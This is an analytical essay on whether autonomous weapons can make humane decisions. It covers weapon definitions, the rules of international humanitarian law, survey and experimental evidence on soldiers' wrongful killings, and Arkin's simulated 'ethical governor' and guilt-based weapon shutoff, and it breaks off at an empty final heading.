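# Can autonomous weapons make humane decisions, and does disagreement between cultures about humaneness undermine the case for them?

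## What is an autonomous weapon, and what makes a decision in war humane?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have used simple ones for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The dispute has widened because armed forces may now use them over larger areas, with software that recognises objects in images, and against people as well as equipment. Some roboticists, philosophers and lawyers think that autonomous weapons could behave more humanely than soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians and prisoners out of fear or anger, or by mistake. Critics reply that a machine cannot make a humane decision, however few people it kills. A separate objection is that cultures disagree so much about what is humane that nobody could tell whether a machine had met the standard.

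### Weapons that pick their own targets

The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the US armed forces. It defines one as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and monitors respect for it, applies nearly the same test in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). A United Nations expert group, the GGE on LAWS, uses similar wording in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which participating states had provisional consensus. It describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target".

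There is still no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse the sub-categories. The American text is due to change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. But the definitions all concern who picks the target and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is, so a fairly crude radar-guided gun can qualify while an advanced image-recognition program may not.

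The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can watch it and call off an attack, provided that it can select and engage targets without further input. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. A commander can switch the gun on and off, but while it is on, it selects its targets and shoots them on its own.

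Remotely piloted drones fall outside the definition, because a person flies them and chooses what to hit. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande report that a strike with one small first-person-view drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Most such drones become useless when jamming or distance cuts the link to the operator, which gives both armies a strong reason to build drones that select targets themselves.

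Homing missiles are harder to classify. When a pilot locks a missile onto one tank, the pilot has chosen the target and the missile only steers. The Department of Defense calls this a semi-autonomous weapon, and also applies the term to weapons sent against a particular group of targets, such as one formation of tanks that an operator has identified. With a missile that searches for any tank of a certain model, the operator describes the target and the weapon determines which objects fit. The chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction in 2026, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. He added that the group's description depended on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

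Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon either, since a person must still order the strike. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI accordingly lists "military decision-support systems" separately. Bondar and Mande want to change the American definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets through the weapons it commands. Their wording would cover a program that assigned buildings to drones and launched the drones, but not one that only proposed a list of buildings to an officer.

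The Phalanx, a gun that the United States Navy mounts on ships, is the standard defensive example. It fires on incoming missiles by itself because the crew would have too little time to judge each one. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising.

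Among offensive weapons, the ICRC's definition includes some loitering munitions, which are explosive drones that circle over an area until they find something to attack. The most discussed recent case is Russia's V2U drone, which CSIS describes as fully autonomous. It remains unclear how independent the drone is. Bondar and Mande write in one place that nobody has fielded end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

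### The rules that protect people in war

International humanitarian law limits how states and armed groups may fight, whether or not they had good reason to go to war. Its main sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, their later protocols, and custom.

Its most basic rule is distinction. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges the parties to a conflict to "at all times distinguish" civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives. They may direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives, and civilians while they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

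Lawful attacks on military targets can still kill civilians, and the rule of proportionality limits how many. Article 51(5)(b) of the same protocol prohibits as indiscriminate an attack "which may be expected to cause incidental loss of civilian life ...", damage to civilian objects, or any combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what could be expected before the attack, so a commander who had good grounds to think a building was empty has not broken the rule merely because a family was inside.

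The article sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on the website of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against these weapons, concedes that human commanders have little objective guidance for judging what is excessive beyond past examples and court precedents. Opinion also changes over time. The essay notes that most people did not judge the saturation bombing of the Second World War excessive, but that similar bombing in Vietnam was far more controversial.

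Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or "out of the fight". This covers a fighter who is in the enemy's power, clearly shows that he wants to surrender, or is unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself. He is protected only if he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape, so a man with a broken leg who keeps firing remains a lawful target. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, and it names wounded, sick and surrendering fighters among the likely victims.

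The law also governs how people treat enemies who are out of the fight. Common Article 3, which has the same wording in all four Geneva Conventions, requires humane treatment in all circumstances for everyone who takes no active part in hostilities, without discrimination by race, religion, sex, wealth or the like. Its drafters wrote it for civil wars, but the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that it sets a minimum for every armed conflict. The article lists forbidden acts, including murder, mutilation, torture, hostage-taking and humiliating treatment, and requires the parties to collect and care for the wounded and sick, but it does not define "humanely".

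Treaties cannot foresee every weapon, so the Martens clause, which first appeared in the Hague Convention of 1899, applies to cases that no treaty covers. In the version that the ICRC quotes from Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in such cases "remain under the protection and authority of the principles of international law", which derive "from established custom, from the principles of humanity" and from the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a binding test that a weapon can fail or an ethical guideline. Either way, its application depends on what people find acceptable at the time, and the ICRC accepts that this changes. Expanding bullets, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions were all once acceptable, while the bans on poison and on killing women and children have lasted for centuries.

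All these duties fall on people and states. The protocol refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not obviously include a weapon. The ICRAC essay raises the possibility that a commander who knows a weapon's limits, and sends it only where the risk of error is tolerable, has met the duty of proportionality himself, even though the weapon has weighed nothing. A machine's "decision" is therefore shorthand for which object the weapon picks out after activation and whether it fires.

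### Three meanings of "humane"

People who argue about humane weapons use "humane" in three ways. A decision is humane in outcome if it causes no more death and suffering than the available alternatives. It is humane in conduct if it respects the rules that protect people in war, whatever the decision-maker feels. It is humane in motive if it comes from concern for the people it affects.

The outcome sense always involves a comparison, so whether a weapon seems humane depends on the alternative. The ICRAC essay describes a hypothetical robot that can recognise people carrying weapons and is sent into a building where civilians may be present. The robot looks humane compared with dropping a 500-pound bomb on the roof. It may look worse than a remotely operated robot with a person watching through its camera, if the radio link is reliable enough to make that a real option.

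Suppose a soldier is clearing a captured trench when she finds an enemy fighter lying unconscious, shot through the thigh, with his rifle beside him. He will live if someone ties a tourniquet. He is hors de combat despite the rifle, as long as he is in no state to use it. The soldier mistakenly believes the wound is fatal and shoots him to end his pain. Her decision is humane in motive but not in the other two senses, because it is unlawful and kills a man who would have recovered.

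If she instead despises the man and wants him dead, but ties the tourniquet because her officer is watching, her decision is humane in conduct and outcome but not in motive. Conduct can also be humane when the outcome is not, as when she treats him out of pity, breaks no rule and moves on without taking the rifle, and ten minutes later he wakes and shoots two medics.

An autonomous weapon in the soldier's place would detect a human shape next to a rifle. If its software is written not to target people who lie still, it holds fire, as the law requires, and the man lives. Critics of these weapons give great weight to the separate question of whether the weapon's restraint could ever have a humane motive.

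### The case for the weapons and the two objections

The ICRC, which wants strict limits on autonomous weapons, describes the main ethical argument in their favour as one about results: greater precision and reliability might bring better respect for the law and less harm. It mentions a secondary argument, that the weapons would protect a military's own troops, but remotely controlled weapons do that too. Part of the appeal lies in what machines lack. *Warfare* quotes Gordon Johnson, of the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command, on robots in 2005: "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders." The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who designed software meant to block unlawful attacks, is the best-known advocate of the argument. Its steps are these:

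1. Soldiers in combat wrongfully kill people whom the law protects, through error and through fear, anger or revenge.
2. Engineers could build autonomous weapons that, in at least some kinds of operation, would cause fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers doing the same job.
3. If two means of doing a legitimate military job are available, and one of them causes fewer wrongful deaths, it is more humane to use that one.
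4. So in those operations it would be more humane to use autonomous weapons than soldiers.

"Humane" here means humane in outcome, with some of the conduct sense as well, because the deaths that the argument counts are wrongful ones.

The objection that machines cannot be humane starts from motive. The ICRC reports a widespread view that people must take part in decisions to kill closely enough to link a human intention to what the weapon finally does. Many who hold it add an argument from dignity, that it matters how a person comes to be killed as well as whether he is. The ICRC classes these among the objections that do not depend on how sophisticated the technology is, so a more accurate weapon would not answer them. In steps:

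1. A decision to kill or spare someone is humane only if the decider understands what is at stake for that person and acts out of concern for him.
2. A machine has neither the understanding nor the concern.
3. So no decision by a machine to kill or spare someone is humane, whatever its results.
4. Nobody should hand decisions about killing to something that cannot make them humanely.
5. So nobody should hand such decisions to autonomous weapons.

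The objection that humaneness cannot be determined makes no claim about what goes on inside a machine. Its target is the yardstick:

1. To show that a weapon decides humanely, or more humanely than a soldier, one needs a standard of humaneness to measure it against.
2. Cultures disagree deeply about what is humane in war.
3. Where cultures disagree so deeply, there is no standard that anyone can establish as correct for all of them.
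4. So nobody can establish that an autonomous weapon decides humanely, or more humanely than a soldier.
5. So the case for the weapons fails, because it depends on a claim that nobody can establish.

Critics can hold the third premise for two reasons. A moral relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to a culture or moral framework, so no standard is correct for everyone. A more cautious critic accepts that some standard may be correct for everyone, but doubts that anyone could prove this to people who start from other values.

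## How humane are the decisions of human soldiers?

The case for autonomous weapons starts from the claim, which nobody disputes, that soldiers wrongfully kill people whom the law protects. To say that a machine would do better, we need some idea of how often this happens and why, but armies rarely collect that information. Ronald Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq.

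### What troops in Iraq reported

The fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) carried out the survey between 28 August and 3 October 2006. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Army Surgeon General's office had sent the team at the request of the American commander in Iraq, mainly to assess the troops' mental health. The commander also wanted to know about ethics, so the team wrote new questions. It asked 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, anonymously, what they thought about the treatment of civilians and insurgents, how they had behaved, whether they would report a comrade, and whether their training had prepared them.

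Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. In Arkin's summary, 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. General David Petraeus, the top American commander in Iraq when the results came out, said this reluctance made him "very concerned", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*.

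Far fewer admitted to doing anything wrong themselves. About 10% said that they had damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked a noncombatant when it was not necessary. Just under 10% said that their unit modified the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders on when its members may use force. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) puts the share of soldiers who had damaged property alone at 13%, and the share willing to report a killing at 44%, where Arkin's summary implies 55%. These differences mean the percentages are approximate, but they do not change the broad picture.

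Attitudes are a poor guide to conduct. More than half of the soldiers did not agree that noncombatants deserve respect, yet only about one in ten reported mistreating anybody. Even if the real number was twice as high, most of the soldiers who did not agree had not mistreated anyone. Some of them may have chosen the middle of the five-point scale, and some rarely left their bases and had little chance to meet a civilian. When the Mental Health Advisory Team (2008) repeated the questions in 2007, it concentrated on reported behaviour because psychologists have found only a weak direct link between attitudes and behaviour. It also acknowledged that nobody had validated the questions.

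If roughly half of all soldiers would not report a killing, as the answers about reporting suggest, commanders will never hear of some killings, and official records will make soldiers look more humane than they are. Arkin suggests that robots working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report abuses, and might deter some. That may well be right, but cameras that select no targets could do the same job.

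A bigger problem is that these figures don't provide an error rate to compare with a weapon's. The questions about misconduct covered insults, property, blows and breaches of the rules of engagement, but not wrongful killing. The percentages are also shares of people, not decisions. A soldier may decide hundreds of times in a tour whether to shoot, and get it wrong once, so knowing that one soldier in ten mistreated somebody at least once doesn't tell us the error rate per engagement.

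The surveys do show when misconduct becomes more likely. In the 2007 data, reports of it rose for roughly the first nine months of a deployment and then fell. The Mental Health Advisory Team attributed the rise to accumulated combat experiences such as ambushes, sniper fire and the sight of dead Americans. Soldiers who screened positive for depression, anxiety or acute stress were about twice as likely to report damaging property needlessly (19.1% against 9.9%). Warner and colleagues later found that post-traumatic stress disorder no longer predicted mistreatment once they accounted for how much combat a soldier had seen. So much of the misconduct seems to come from the effects of combat on fairly ordinary people.

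### Why soldiers kill the wrong people

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare these weapons with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons clearly and does not let emotion affect his judgment. In an example from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, a soldier comes across children playing with toy guns, recognises their mother's fear, and holds fire. Heller changes the example so that the soldier is a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier may well misread the mother's face or the boys' game, or simply shoot.

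Heller collects experiments to show that people behave this way, beginning with cognitive biases, which are systematic errors that come from quick, intuitive thinking. Fleming, Bandy and Kimble showed American military cadets a man's face, then briefly showed them a man in civilian dress who held either a gun or a harmless object such as a drill. The cadets had to decide as fast as possible whether to shoot. They wrongly shot men with tools more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothes. In another experiment, Jessica Witt and James Brockmole had students identify objects in pictures while holding either a gun or a ball. Students holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, which suggests that carrying a rifle may bias soldiers in the same way.

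Heller cites a Norwegian study in which 59% of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. He gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to tiredness and how much to obedience. Another study isolates the effect of fatigue better, finding that soldiers were 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake after 49 minutes of a demanding mental task. Soldiers can also kill the wrong person by missing their intended target. In an Army simulation with 2,000 soldiers, a quarter hit fewer than the 23 out of 40 targets needed to pass.

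The evidence on fear is stronger. Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues made police officers anxious and then confronted them with suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. The anxious officers made almost twice as many errors as calmer ones, shooting nearly one in five of the surrendering suspects. Katherine Gamble and colleagues found that infantry under high stress shot at more targets, whether friend or foe, and attributed this to self-preservation. These results support what may be Arkin's best argument, that a robot does not need to protect itself and so can wait when it is unsure what it is looking at. The argument does not depend on the robot being clever, but it applies equally to a robot operated remotely by a person who makes the decision.

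Heller's military evidence on anger is a correlation. American soldiers who were angry were more likely to hit and kick noncombatants, abuse them verbally and damage property needlessly. MHAT IV found much the same. Anger probably does cause some of this, but soldiers whom the enemy attacks most often are likely to be both angrier and in more frequent contact with hostile crowds, and a survey cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Heller has even less evidence on social bias. He relies on the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, the tendency of close groups to seek unanimity at the expense of checking whether they are right, and on a review of the conditions that make it worse, such as outside threats, time pressure and strong leadership. Armies do have these conditions, but he cites no experiment in which groupthink led soldiers to shoot the wrong person.

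The experiments are good evidence about the direction of these effects but weak evidence about their size in war, because several used students or police officers and the researchers designed the tasks to provoke mistakes. They are enough to rule out an idealised soldier as the standard for judging autonomous weapons, but they don't establish how often real soldiers make mistakes.

### Iran Air Flight 655

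On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them and shot it down minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

Investigators used the phrase "scenario fulfilment" for part of what went wrong. As Arkin explains it, people under stress use new information only in ways that fit what they already believe, and neglect or distort the rest. On the Vincennes the process went roughly like this:

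1. The crew were already in a gun battle and expected that aircraft might join it.
2. An operator picked up an identification signal that he associated with Iranian F-14s, and others in the control room began to treat the aircraft as one.
3. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, which seemed to confirm that it was hostile.
4. Crew members raised the possibility that it was a civilian flight, but this did not change the captain's working assumption.
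5. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when the ship's Aegis combat system had it climbing.

Heller uses the case as an example of both confirmation bias, the habit of giving more weight to evidence for what one already thinks, and "undertrust", in which operators ignore a machine that is right. Some later analysts suspect a third explanation, that crew members were reading out correct figures for the wrong plane. The computers had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number had passed to an American aircraft that was descending a long way off.

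If the crew's fears led them to misread the data, a machine that used the recorded altitude would have avoided at least that error. If the confusion came from the track numbers, part of the fault lay in the design of the system. Either way, an autonomous weapon could still have shot down the airliner, without any scenario fulfilment, if its programmers had given it a bad rule. For example, they might have programmed it to fire at any aircraft that left a military airfield, flew towards the ship and ignored repeated warnings. Flight 655 met that description while climbing peacefully towards Dubai.

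Experience does not seem to reduce bias. In a later experiment that Heller describes, trained officers in a ship's air-defence unit judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six realistic 18-minute scenarios. They ignored background probabilities, gave too much weight to the order in which information arrived, and remembered evidence that supported their conclusions better than evidence that did not. The experienced officers were as biased as the trainees.

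People also make fatal mistakes when they are not in danger themselves. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, although nobody was shooting at the drone's operators. The military expected a suicide attack from a particular make and model of car in that area, and the operators discounted signs that the car they were watching was a different one. The general who investigated blamed confirmation bias. Here too, a machine ordered to find a car of that description could plausibly make the same mistake.

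### Soldiers who held their fire

The examples so far are all failures, and looking only at failures will give a low estimate of how humane soldiers are. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer discusses soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not want to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw a man run along the top of a trench holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but this man seemed to him "visibly a fellow-creature". Robert Graves, in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting him.

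Both men were enemy combatants and neither was hors de combat, so the law did not protect them, and a weapon that followed it perfectly could have fired. Walzer's cases involve a kind of restraint that a count of unlawful killings does not measure. The compassion behind that restraint can save people whom the rules of war do not protect, whether or not it has moral value of its own.

It is unclear how many lives such restraint saves, because the cases come from memoirs, and writers remember unusual encounters better than ordinary ones. Even in these cases, the restraint may not have saved anyone. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, and Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the bather.

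In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the American army historian S.L.A. Marshall claimed that on average only about 15% of American infantrymen in the Second World War had fired at the enemy in a given engagement. If he was right, some sort of restraint was extremely common. Arkin cites the figure as a human failing, adding that 80% had the opportunity to fire. If true, it would more naturally suggest that most soldiers are far less dangerous than Arkin's other evidence implies.

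But it probably isn't true, at least as a statistic. Marshall said he drew it from group interviews with some 400 infantry companies. The historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that he found no trace of the calculation in Marshall's surviving notes, and that an officer who had accompanied Marshall did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen, who studied wartime questionnaires from Canadian infantry officers, found no sign that their men generally failed to shoot. Some soldiers certainly did not fire, but they may have been frightened, had no visible target, or seen no reason to reveal their position. Even an accurate figure would therefore have been weak evidence of mercy.

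Better evidence on restraint comes from *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study by the ICRC. It covered the armed forces of Australia and the Philippines, and less centralised armed groups in countries including Mali and South Sudan. The researchers concluded that instruction in the law works better when it is intensive and when soldiers connect the rules with values they already hold, such as a professional soldier's honour. They also found that a soldier's peers can influence him as much as his officers do. His unit's jokes and informal punishments may therefore affect his conduct more than a lecture on the Geneva Conventions.

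This complicates Heller's account of social pressure. The loyalty that leads soldiers to cover up for a friend can also stop the friend from doing anything that would disgrace the unit. Group norms may increase or reduce restraint, depending on what the group expects, and commanders have some influence over those expectations. The ICRC's study has the same weakness as the Army's surveys, because it relies on what fighters told researchers about themselves and their groups.

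### Is the answer to improve the soldiers?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens, replying to Arkin in *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* (2012), points out that human failings may be a reason to improve soldiers rather than replace them. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Heller quotes, also wants money spent on better ethical training and monitoring instead of "technological 'hopeware'". Heller answers that training cannot correct these failings. Reviews for the American and Canadian militaries found that warning people about their biases, or telling them to consider the opposite view, does little good when they have to decide in seconds.

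The Army has in effect tested the proposal. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, it had revised its training to give battlefield ethics more attention by the time it published the 2006 survey results. Warner and colleagues write that no systematic programme existed by mid-2007, when the next survey found misconduct at similar levels. The general commanding the forces in central Iraq then ordered one. Senior officers taught their subordinates, who taught theirs, down to the smallest groups. Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* to start discussion of the treatment of civilians, looting, killing, and reporting abuse.

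Warner and colleagues compared survey responses from 397 soldiers of one brigade before the training with those from 421 soldiers about three months after it. Reports of needless damage to property fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. The share who had witnessed a comrade mistreating a noncombatant fell from 8.6% to 2.9%, and the share who would report a comrade for killing an innocent noncombatant rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Reports of hitting and kicking also fell, from 6.1% to 3.3%, but that difference could be due to chance.

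These are large changes for about an hour of discussion, but the researchers did not assign soldiers to training at random, and they could not follow individuals because the surveys were anonymous. The training may also have taught soldiers which answers their commanders want. However, the soldiers surveyed afterwards had seen more combat in several respects, which would normally predict worse behaviour. Some real improvement seems likely to me only if we also trust the drop in misconduct that soldiers said they had witnessed, since they had less reason to hide other people's misconduct than their own.

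Heller and Warner don't really conflict, because they address different failings. Discussion led by a respected sergeant can make soldiers less willing to kick a prisoner or wreck a house, but nothing in Warner's results suggests that it helps a frightened young soldier tell a phone from a pistol in half a second. Tonkens's proposal is therefore more promising for preventing deliberate abuse than for preventing honest mistakes. If machines have an advantage over soldiers, they might have it in both.

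The proposal answers a hasty version of Arkin's argument, which moves straight from the failings of soldiers to the need for robots, but it does not refute the comparative claim. If soldiers on a certain kind of mission wrongfully killed ten people in every thousand engagements, and training cut this to five, a weapon that would kill seven would no longer be an improvement, but one that would kill three still would be. An army could also train its soldiers and use the weapon. Improving soldiers raises the standard that a machine has to beat, and whether any machine beats it has to be measured.

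Autonomous weapons should therefore be compared with a rested, well-led unit that has good ethics training and does the same job with the best equipment available, including remotely operated robots. If an army could field such a unit but doesn't, comparing a new weapon with its exhausted, badly led troops would make the weapon look better than it is. But exhaustion is often unavoidable in a long battle, and then the tired soldier is the fair comparison.

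## How have engineers tried to build humane limits into weapons?

Ronald Arkin responded to the failings of soldiers by writing the laws of war into a robot's software. With funding from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor", which checks each attack the robot's software proposes and blocks any that break its rules before the hardware can carry them out. It is named after the device James Watt used to stop steam engines from running too fast. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the governor as largely a bolt-on part, so engineers could in principle add it to a robot whose other software takes no account of the law.

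### How the governor works

Arkin's team classes some of a robot's possible responses in a given situation as lethal, and some of the lethal ones as unethical. When the control software proposes a lethal response, a component called the governor must either confirm that the response is ethical or replace it, usually with the "null response" of not firing. The governor can allow, change or stop an attack, but it cannot start one.

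"Ethical" here means consistent with two lists of rules. Programmers draw the prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the obligations from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. Each rule has a plain-English description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula that a computer can evaluate as true or false. Before the robot may fire, all of these conditions must hold:

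1. A person has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and the attack serves a military need.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty to pass a threshold that its users fixed before the mission.
3. No active prohibition applies.
4. At least one active obligation applies, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.
5. Some combination of weapon and firing position would destroy the target without causing more civilian harm than the target's importance allows.

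If any condition fails, the robot does not fire. If the reason is a prohibition, the governor also tells the operator which one. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot should leave him alone and ask nearby troops to take him prisoner. If the problem is only uncertain identification, the robot can move to get a better view, even at some risk to itself.

The fourth condition is stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to shoot enemy combatants but does not require it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate, partly because explicit orders make it easier to trace who was responsible for a killing. The robot therefore cannot attack an enemy soldier unless it has orders to do so. But once an obligation applies, the design includes no check for reasons to spare him. If the orders were to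 engage all enemy infantry in an area, the governor would let the robot shoot Orwell's soldier as he ran along the trench holding up his trousers.

### A funeral and a convoy

In September 2006 the Associated Press reported that the American military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. Arkin's team rebuilt the event in MissionLab, its simulator for robot missions. In the simulation, a drone patrols a fixed route with permission to attack enemy troops inside marked "kill zones", and finds a group of fighters in a cemetery within one of them. The control software, which the team had set to attack any enemy it identified, proposes to fire. The governor turns the data into simple statements: the target is in the kill zone, the drone has identified it, and it is close to a cultural landmark. One of the prohibitions covers identified targets near cultural landmarks, so the governor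 blocks the attack and sends the reason to the commander.

This is a fair demonstration that the logic works, but it doesn't show a machine being more humane than people, because the people in the original case also held their fire. In translating the law into code, the programmer also changed what it forbids, which was a decision about the conduct of war, whether or not he thought of it that way. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage. The prototype's rule forbids attacks on anything *near* a cultural landmark, and counts an ordinary cemetery as one. That is more protective than the treaty, and fighters who learned of it could gather in cemeteries.

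The drone never gets as far as choosing a weapon in the cemetery case, but it does in another of the team's simulations, where an enemy convoy has stopped near a hospital, a full apartment building and a stationary taxi. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy, and the drone has an obligation to engage it. The software starts with the most effective weapon on board, a 500-pound guided bomb, and works through the positions from which the drone could release it. It rejects any position in which the blast would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, and any in which it would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that damage. From the remaining positions it picks the one with the least expected harm. The governor then permits the attack, although the people in the taxi may die.

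The software moves on to a weaker weapon only if the stronger one fails the test. In the team's invented figures, the bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile had a 20% chance, but endangered civilians only within 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires. If each missile's chance of success was independent of the others, firing all four would have destroyed the convoy about 59% of the time, and would quite possibly have spared the taxi. A humane commander might prefer that option, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions when choosing weapons to minimise civilian harm. The prototype never compares the two options, because it stops searching once the bomb passes. A programmer could easily fix this, but would first have to decide how much chance of military success to give up to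 protect the people in the taxi.

All of this took place in simulation. The team told the simulated drone what was a convoy and what was a hospital, made up the blast radii, and did not compare its performance with human crews' in the same situations. Arkin calls the work "baby-steps" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* and says that it is far from a system anyone could field.

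### Guilt as an off switch

Arkin's team expected the governor to make mistakes, so it designed another component, the "ethical adaptor", to limit the damage. The adaptor keeps a running number that the team calls guilt, though it makes clear that the robot does not feel any. Before each shot, the governor estimates the harm to civilians, friendly troops and civilian buildings. Afterwards the robot assesses the actual harm, and if this exceeds the estimate by more than a set margin, the guilt number goes up. Operators can also raise it by criticising the robot.

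As the number rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum it switches off all of them, and the robot can do nothing but support work such as reconnaissance. The number never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it. The formula, which the team adapted from a psychological model of human guilt, is

Guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

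where *β* is a weighted sum of the harm, *θ* is a threshold that the designers set for each robot, and *a* is a factor between 0 and 1 that gets smaller as the mission gets more important.

In the team's demonstration, a robot helicopter drops a guided bomb on an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects serious damage to a civilian building. Each civilian death has a weight of 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target justified have a weight of 50 for each level of excess, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the threshold does not appear in the published sum:

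0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The maximum is 100, and 57.75 is enough to switch off the bombs. The robot attacks its next target with Hellfires and kills more civilians than it had estimated. This brings it to the maximum, which switches off all its weapons.

The team chose these weights arbitrarily and says so. With the same weights, the same two deaths and ruined building would have produced 77 points on an unimportant mission and 38.5 on a very important one. The trigger for the calculation is a more interesting problem, because a raid that kills twenty civilians, exactly as the governor forecast, adds no guilt unless a person intervenes. The adaptor therefore measures how bad the robot's forecasts are. That is useful, because a robot that keeps underestimating the harm it does should not be carrying bombs. But it is not much like human guilt, since people often feel guiltiest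 about harm they saw coming.

The adaptor also depends on somebody finding out about the harm. In the demonstration, troops happened to be close enough to discover the bodies. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the American military took more than two weeks to admit that it had killed civilians, and a robot with an adaptor would have kept its weapons throughout.

### Getting people to accept responsibility

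The philosopher Robert Sparrow had objected that using fully autonomous robots would be wrong because we could not fairly hold anyone responsible for their war crimes. Arkin and colleagues answered with a "responsibility advisor", a program that requires an operator to accept responsibility before the mission begins. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of the last training course, then selects a mission that a commander has already approved. The screen shows the obligations to use force one at a time, with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each obligation. It then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types his or her name to take responsibility for the mission.

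The advisor also handles overrides. One person can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving a reason. Making it fire when the governor has blocked it takes two people with separate authorisation codes, and the system reports the decision to military lawyers and international authorities. The team suggests that it may be wiser to leave out this second override, so that the robot can err only towards holding fire.

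The team had built only part of the advisor when it published the design. In the one test it reports, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user, and the right warnings appeared for both missions tested: the cemetery case and one from a video in which an Apache helicopter pilot is told to kill a wounded man. The team left the question of whether the warnings would change anyone's behaviour to later experiments. Operators might click through them without reading, as people often do with a website's terms and conditions. The procedure still records who agreed to what, which would help an investigator even if the operator had barely read the screen.

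### What if the robot misidentifies the target?

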